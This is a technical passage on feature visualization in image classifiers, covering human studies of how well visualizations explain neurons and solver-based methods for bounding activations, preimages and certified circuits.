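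Measurements on a trained network also suggest that the maximum is a poor guide to what a neuron does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect. The top tenth accounted for 31 per cent, so strongly activating photographs matter more than average ones, but most of the effect comes from the other nine tenths. The top half accounted for 77 per cent.

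A channel can also respond to different things at different activation levels. One channel in a late layer responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. An optimal visualization of that channel might well show snow, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that it also responds to dog-like animals. Another channel responded to different kinds of birds at different levels, so a reader who saw only its peak would be roughly right about what it responds to.

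Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler neurons are easier to read, as their theory suggests. For 84 units of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), they measured the angle by which the gradient changed direction during the search. Units with smaller angles in the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and interpretability score. But they found no relationship between interpretability and how far the whole search path strayed from a straight line. They regard the result as preliminary.

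### A large shortfall with a similar image

Sometimes a solver or a longer search finds a much higher activation on an image that shows the same pattern. In the simplest case, the original image is just a faded version of the better one. If pixels run from −1 to 1 and a first-layer neuron has no bias, halving the contrast of its best image halves the activation, so the faded image falls 50 per cent short of the maximum but still shows the right pattern. For a channel, the better image may just contain more copies of the same texture.

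The description of what activates the neuron most can then stand, though it is no better a guide to weaker responses than before. But any figures based on the visualization's activation need correcting. Suppose a photograph reaches 40 per cent of the visualization's activation, and the visualization reaches half the true maximum. The photograph then reaches only 20 per cent of the maximum, so the neuron's range extends much further beyond ordinary photographs than it seemed to.

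Deciding whether two images are similar enough takes judgement, and someone who already believes a neuron detects fur will tend to see fur in both. A fairer test is to show each image to a different group of people. If both groups describe the neuron the same way and make the same predictions about new photographs, the shortfall hasn't changed the interpretation.

### A large shortfall with a different image

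If the better image shows something else, the original picture still shows something that activates the neuron, but not what activates it most in that domain. The three-ReLU neuron from the branch-and-bound example has an activation of 1 at black and 2 at light grey. Someone who had described it as a detector of black should keep black in the description and add light grey.

An image that activates the neuron more strongly does not necessarily explain it better. It may look like noise, as Fischetti and Jo's optimal images did. If the gap comes from the regularizer, the lower activation is a deliberate tradeoff to make the image easier to read.

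Raising the activation may also move the image further from anything the network normally processes. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations usually activate units far more than any photograph does, so a visualization can fall well short of the true maximum and still lie far outside the natural range. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, however, some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its visualization did. These photographs, found without a solver, are direct evidence that modern regularized visualizations can fall short of the true maximum.

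Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the trade-off mathematically. They look for the distribution closest to that of natural images whose average activation reaches a chosen level. The solution multiplies the probability of each image x by e^(k·a(x)), where a(x) is the activation for that image, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger k gives a higher average activation and a distribution further from the natural one. In a toy model that used points on a plane instead of images, raising the average activation from 5 to 7 increased this distance from 0.15 to 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1.

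Inception-V1 also processes visualizations differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues chose ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each class's output unit. At every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced, scaled so that photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and photographs of different classes scored 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, visualizations scored close to 0 when compared with photographs of their own class, about the same as photographs of a different class would. The similarity rose only in the last third.

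Visualizations are unusual images, which could explain their low scores. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs of objects the network had never learned to classify. Through most of the network, photographs of the same unfamiliar class still resembled one another much more than visualizations resembled photographs of their class. The low scores therefore need more explanation than the kind of unfamiliarity these photographs have, although visualizations may be far more unusual than the photographs.

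The test covered only output units in one network. It also compared activations position by position, so an image with the right parts in unusual places would get a low score. It still shows that an output unit can reach a high activation through earlier activations that differ from those photographs produce.

Nobody appears to have run this test on an exact maximum. For a network small enough for an exact solver, one could run it on both the visualization and the solver's image. If the solver's image scored lower, it would probably be a worse guide to how the network handles photographs, even though it activates the neuron more strongly.

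Some newer methods do not try to maximize the activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real photographs. ResNet-50 classified 99.9 per cent of VITAL's class visualizations as the intended class, compared with 21.3 per cent of those made with Fourier coefficients. The Fourier search had raised the intended class's score, but another class usually scored higher. If a VITAL image's activation falls short of the true maximum, the search has not failed, because the method has a different goal.

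### A certified gap too loose to decide

If the certified gap is large and nobody has found a better image, the check is inconclusive, and a reader should trust the picture about as much as before. Visualizations of large networks are all at best this uncertain, because no published study gives certified bounds for them. This matters less than it may seem to, because even a proof that the image is optimal wouldn't show how the neuron responds to most photographs. Claims about those responses need other evidence whatever the solver finds.

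### What people learn from visualizations

Several experiments have measured how well visualizations help people predict a unit's response. In Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, participants had to choose which of two photographs activated a channel of Inception-V1 more. The photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range. As a guide, they saw either visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method or other photographs that strongly activated the channel. In most versions of the experiment, they also saw images that activated the channel least.

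A harder task tests whether people can tell which part of an image matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants chose the copy with the higher activation. The study involved 323 crowd workers, and two of its authors also did the task as experts.

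| Study and task | Correct with visualizations | Correct with photographs | Correct with no guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 participants | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 participants | 72% | 91% | not reported |
| The same 23 participants, with a single guide image | 65% | 73% | not reported |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, crowd workers, covered photographs | 67% | 67% | 60% |
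| Zimmermann and colleagues, two experts, covered photographs | 69% | 73% | 62% |

Scores with visualizations were above the 50 per cent expected from guessing in each task, so visualizations carry some information. But photographs were at least as useful in every comparison. In the task with covered photographs, always choosing the copy with the more visible main object gave 63 per cent without any guide, only 4 points below the crowd workers' score with visualizations.

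These scores do not contradict the theorems. A reader's guesses may happen to suit a particular neuron, and choosing between two extreme photographs is easier than predicting the response to an arbitrary one. Geirhos and colleagues add that nobody currently knows how to tell in advance which neurons a reader's guesses will suit.

In a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs guided participants better than visualizations did in every network where they tested both. For two of the networks, they also replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. The scores of participants guided by visualizations then fell almost to chance, so the visualizations hardly helped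 even slightly below the top of the range.

Newer visualizations have done better. Fel and colleagues' MACO images helped people with covered photographs. But *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that the MACO study tested only output units, whose meaning training had fixed in advance, whereas the 2021 study tested channels inside the network.

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to describe class visualizations in their own words. Descriptions of VITAL images were closer to the correct class than descriptions of images made with older methods. For inner neurons, participants rated how well each image matched the photographs that most activated the neuron. They also preferred VITAL on this task, but the comparison favoured it because VITAL builds its images to resemble such photographs.

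Participants in the *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) experiment saw a feature's visualization together with its top photographs and heatmaps showing where it responded. They then either pointed to where the feature would appear in a new image or described it in words. This is close to how researchers work, but the design can't isolate what the visualization contributes.

None of these studies measured how far the visualizations fell short of the true maximum, so they can't show whether people would do better with images closer to it. An experiment could test this on a network small enough for an exact solver, with one group of people seeing the ordinary visualizations and another seeing the solver's images. If both groups predicted the neuron's responses equally well, even a large shortfall would not matter for this purpose.

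### Visualizations as a source of hypotheses

The main defence of feature visualization is that it is meant to be used with other tools. Olah and colleagues recommended this in 2017, writing that by itself it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They saw its particular strength as separating what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it, such as a bird from the branch it sits on. The experiment with covered photographs tested this fairly directly and found no benefit over photographs on average, though there may be one for particular neurons.

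Geirhos and colleagues, who are critical of feature visualization, similarly advise researchers to use visualizations to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm those hypotheses, and always to combine visualizations with photographs from a dataset. Someone who controls a network can also alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

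A large shortfall does much less harm when a visualization is used only to suggest a hypothesis. A picture that reaches 60 per cent of the maximum activation can still suggest that a neuron detects fur. Researchers can then test this on photographs they did not use to form the hypothesis, such as furry objects that aren't animals and animals without fur. They should include photographs that activate the neuron only moderately, since Oikarinen and Weng found that these account for most of a channel's effect. A better image from a solver gives them another hypothesis to test in the same way.

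## Certified questions that say more than the maximum

If a neuron detects fur, images without fur should not activate it strongly. Researchers usually test such a prediction on photographs, but a solver can test it on every image in the input domain by maximizing the activation over only the images that lack the supposed feature. The same solvers can describe all the images that activate a neuron strongly, or check which parts of the network it depends on. These answers often help more with interpretation than the maximum does, since very different neurons can share the same maximum.

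### Bounding the activation without the feature

Let D₀ be the set of images in the input domain that lack the feature. Let t be the activation above which the neuron counts as strongly active, for example a level that only 1 per cent of photographs exceed. The solver then finds

the maximum of a(x), subject to x being in D₀.

A certified upper bound of t or lower supports the claim, and an image in D₀ with an activation above t refutes it.

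A low bound shows that the feature is necessary for a strong response. To show that it is also sufficient, one minimizes the activation over the images that contain the feature and checks that the certified lower bound is above t. At least one image must also produce an activation above t, because a neuron that never exceeds t would pass the first test for any feature.

Suppose someone claims that the earlier first-layer neuron, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.3, detects a white first pixel. Let t be 0.5. The pre-activation is at most 0.2 when the first pixel is black and at least 0.7 when it is white, so both tests support the claim. But the result depends on how we define the absence of the feature. If "lacks the feature" means only that the first pixel is no brighter than mid-grey, the pre-activation can reach 1.2, and the claim fails.

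### Writing "lacks the feature" as constraints

Features tied to a fixed place are the easiest to exclude. To test the claim that a neuron responds to a stroke in the upper half of a digit, one can set the upper half to black and let the other pixels vary. Fixing pixels also tends to make the problem easier to solve.

A verifier can also help find which parts of an image matter. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) start from an image and free its pixels one at a time, allowing each free pixel to change by a limited amount. If the verifier proves that the label can't change, the pixel stays free. If it finds a change that alters the label, they fix the pixel again and count it as part of the explanation. If it times out, they put the pixel in a separate group and leave it free in later tests. For one digit and a network with about 230,000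 ReLUs, the pixels with a proven effect covered a small part of the image and suggested a recognizable change to the digit. An older definition, which counts timeouts as part of the explanation, marked a large part of the image. To apply the method to a neuron, one would test whether its activation stays above t instead of whether the label stays the same.

Features that can appear anywhere are harder to exclude. To rule out vertical edges, one could require horizontally adjacent pixels to differ by at most 0.1, which takes two linear inequalities for each of the 756 pairs in a 28 × 28 image. But brightness could still rise from black to white over ten steps, which many people would call a blurred edge. A stricter limit would exclude the blurred edge, but also many textures that contain no edge.

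Nobody can write down fur this way. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make the same point about stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. One would have to describe every possible position, shape and orientation in terms of pixels, and anyone who could do that wouldn't need machine learning to detect stop signs. They use a second network g as the detector. For a neuron, the property becomes:

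if g(x) = "no fur", then a(x) ≤ t.

The program contains both networks, which share the same pixel variables, and "no fur" is a linear constraint on g's output.

Xie and colleagues tested classifiers rather than hidden neurons, checking whether a network always outputs a class when a separate detector reports that class. For digit networks with three hidden layers of ten ReLUs, their verifier timed out once and found a counterexample in every other case. For traffic signs shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, it proved the property for every network. They attribute this result to the low resolution.

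If the detector g misses fur that a person can plainly see in an image, the solver may return that image as a counterexample, so a person should look at any counterexample before rejecting the claim. If g detects fur in an image that has none, the solver never searches that image, and a proof doesn't cover it. Making g more sensitive to fur reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Xie and colleagues also recommend training the detector on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't make the same mistakes.

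The counterexample may also be noise. A noise image can refute a claim about all possible pixel patterns, but the researcher probably meant only photographs. Xie and colleagues suggest adding an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and considering only images that it reproduces closely. Limiting the error of each pixel keeps the constraints linear. However, the autoencoder is only an approximate test of whether an image looks like a photograph, and it may reproduce some noise well too.

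### Describing every image above a threshold

One can also ask for all the images with an activation of at least t, a set called a preimage, without guessing the feature first. For the three-ReLU neuron from the branch-and-bound example and t = 0.8, the preimage consists of two separate ranges of pixel values, from 0 to 0.05 and from 0.6 to 0.9. The maximum is at 0.75, so finding it would not reveal the dark range.

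Exact preimages take too long to compute for most networks, so researchers approximate them with a region that contains the preimage or one that lies within it. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) computes a region guaranteed to contain the whole preimage. The method takes a weighted sum of the pixels, c·x, and finds a lower bound on it over all images with a(x) ≥ t. If c picks out a single pixel and the bound is 0.6, that pixel has a brightness of at least 0.6 in every image that activates the neuron to at least t.

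Ordinary bound propagation can't use the condition a(x) ≥ t, because it concerns the network's output. Kotha and colleagues add it with a multiplier γ, much as Beta-CROWN adds the constraints from splits. For any γ of zero or more and any image in the preimage,

c·x ≥ c·x + γ(t − a(x)).

The minimum of the right side over the whole domain is therefore a valid lower bound for the preimage, and a standard verifier can bound that minimum. The condition also narrows the ranges of hidden neurons. Because information now flows backward from the output as well as forward, the method has to go through the layers repeatedly.

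On a small network with two inputs, a mixed-integer solver took 1,562 seconds to find a region 1.47 times the size of the preimage. The new method took 4 seconds but gave a region 4.39 times the size. With the input domain split into four parts, it took 12 seconds and gave a region 1.14 times the size. Splitting helps when a single region fits the preimage poorly. In the three-ReLU example, a single range has to run from 0 to 0.9 to cover the preimage, so it includes greys that do not activate the neuron.

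For images, Kotha and colleagues expect the method to work best with boxes, which give a separate range for each pixel. But boxes can be uninformative, as they are for the earlier example of a first-layer neuron with 392 weights of 1 or −1 and 392 tiny ones. If half of the weights in each group are positive and the bias is zero, the neuron's maximum is about 198. An image can fall short of that by 10 per cent, or about 20, and no single pixel contributes more than 1. Any one pixel can therefore take any value from black to white, so the box is the whole domain. A better choice of c is the average brightness of the 196 pixels with a weight of 1, which must be at least 0.90. Choosing such a c for a deeper neuron requires already having an idea of what the neuron detects.

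*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, by Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), approximates the preimage with regions that lie entirely inside it. Bound propagation gives a linear function that never exceeds the activation. Wherever this function is at least t, the activation is too, so those images form one such region, with flat sides. Splitting on ReLUs gives more regions, which together cover more of the preimage.

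They used this to find the set of changes to a digit that leave its label correct, for a network labelled 6 × 100. When each pixel could change by 0.08, 522 regions covered about 75 per cent of the set in five minutes. At 0.09, 733 regions covered only 16.5 per cent in more than eight minutes. They also let the pixels in a small patch take any value. The method covered the whole set for a 3 × 3 patch at the centre of the image, but only 38 per cent for a 4 × 4 patch. A visualization of a late neuron lets all 784 pixels vary, not just 16. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to convolutional networks, with patches of up to 6 × 6 pixels.

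These methods estimate the size of the preimage from random images, which works badly if only a tiny fraction of images activate the neuron strongly. The sum of 784 one-pixel functions averages about 212 on random images and hardly ever exceeds 250, so no realistic sample would include an image that scores above 700. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, by Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), offers regions that are correct with high confidence and limited error, but without absolute proof. It also relies on samples, so it probably handles very rare activations badly.

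### Listing several near-optimal images

A mixed-integer solver can look for a second image that activates the neuron almost as strongly as the first but differs from it. If the first image is almost entirely black and white, as in small fully connected networks, one adds the constraint

Σ (1 − x_p) + Σ x_p ≥ k,

where the first sum runs over its white pixels and the second over its black ones. The sums measure how far the new image is from the first, so k sets the minimum difference. Each further image adds another constraint of this kind.

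If the solver has found three images and its upper bound for images far from all three is below 90 per cent of the maximum, it has proved that every image reaching 90 per cent is close to one of those three.

Pixel distance can be misleading, though, because inverting the 392 pixels with tiny weights would count as a very different image. Applying the same constraint to the binary variables δ instead of to the pixels requires a different set of active ReLUs. In the three-ReLU example, requiring only one ReLU to change could return the same pixel value, 0.75, because h₃ switches on exactly there. Requiring two to change gives the other peak, at black. No published study appears to have listed a neuron's near-optimal images in this way.

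### Certifying a circuit

A researcher may also claim that a neuron detects dog heads by combining an eye detector with a snout detector. This is a claim about a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers use patching, which replaces the outputs of all components outside the circuit with fixed values, such as zeros or averages. If the network's output barely changes, they call the circuit faithful.

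Researchers usually check this on a limited number of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN to check it over continuous regions. They define three kinds of guarantee:

- **Input robustness:** with the other components patched to fixed values, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output for every input in a region.
- **Patching robustness:** for given inputs, the outputs stay within δ even if the other components take any values that they could produce on inputs in a region.
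- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no unnecessary components, in one of four senses of increasing strictness.

The check for input robustness places the network and a copy of the circuit side by side, feeds both the same input, and uses the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. The check for patching robustness gives the two different inputs, and the copy takes the values of its missing components from the full network.

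The experiments compared two versions of a search that starts with the whole network and removes components one by one. One version removes a component if the circuit still agrees with the network on three sample images. The other also requires a proof that they agree on all images within a small distance of those three. The digit network had layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons. The other three networks were convolutional, and their components were filters.

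| Network | Components | Change allowed per pixel | Sample-based circuits: average size | Sample-based circuits: share robust | Certified circuits: average size | Certified circuits: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
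| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust. The sample-based search took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues left out the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the verifier couldn't determine whether the sample-based circuit was robust.

Most of the sample-based circuits thus failed on some input very close to the images used to find them, and adding a few components fixed this. But certified circuits grow with the input region they cover. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.05, they contained about 29 of the 34 neurons on average, which hardly narrows down which neurons matter. Over the full pixel range, a certified circuit might well be the entire network.

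Patching tests gave similar results. Depending on the network, 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found by patching in zeros or averages were robust to other plausible values. On CIFAR-10, every method kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so even the certified circuit explained little.

Removing components one by one can get stuck, much like gradient ascent. In an example adapted from Hadad and colleagues, component A computes the right answer, while B and C produce identical outputs that cancel out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, yet A alone would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that removal can't get stuck like this if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. They also show that certifying input and patching robustness together ensures this property, under certain conditions on the regions.

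Under the same assumption, they can compute a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. They look for small sets of components whose removal makes the network fail the test. Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each of these sets, so the bound is the size of the smallest selection that does this. In some of their runs on digits, the circuit they had found was this size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

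Applying this to a visualization would mean using the target neuron's activation as the output. A certified circuit would then show which earlier neurons are enough to reproduce the target neuron's response near a given image, but not what those earlier neurons detect.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that a circuit stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. This makes the result more reproducible, but it doesn't prove that the circuit agrees with the network on every input in a region.

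### What "verify" means in tests on generated pictures

Methods that test descriptions on samples work on much larger networks. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose neurons that respond much more strongly to some photographs than to most. They group each neuron's top photographs by appearance and use a vision-language model to suggest a description for each group. In the "Verify" step, they generate pictures from each description with a text-to-image model and count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of the original photographs do. For one neuron in ResNet-18, 98 per cent of the pictures of a "curly dense coat" passed, compared with 26 per cent for "small round beards", another description suggested by its top photographs.

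For ResNet-50, the average pass rate was 86.3 per cent, against 57.9 per cent for descriptions from an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect. Part of this lead comes from the verification step, which discards descriptions with below-average pass rates before the rest are averaged. Without that step, the average was 72.9 per cent, still well ahead of CLIP-Dissect.

The test checks whether the described feature is usually enough to activate the neuron. It can't show that the feature is necessary, because every picture is meant to contain it. A neuron that responds equally to curly coats and shaggy carpets could get a perfect score. A bound over images without curly coats would test necessity directly, but no solver can currently compute a useful one for a late neuron in ResNet-50.

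One could extend the test by generating pictures of carpets, smooth-haired dogs and other things without curly coats. If any picture strongly activated the neuron, and a person confirmed that it contained no curly coat, it would refute the claim as conclusively as a solver's counterexample and would be more likely to resemble a photograph. If none strongly activated it, the claim would be more plausible but still unproven, since the pictures are only a sample.
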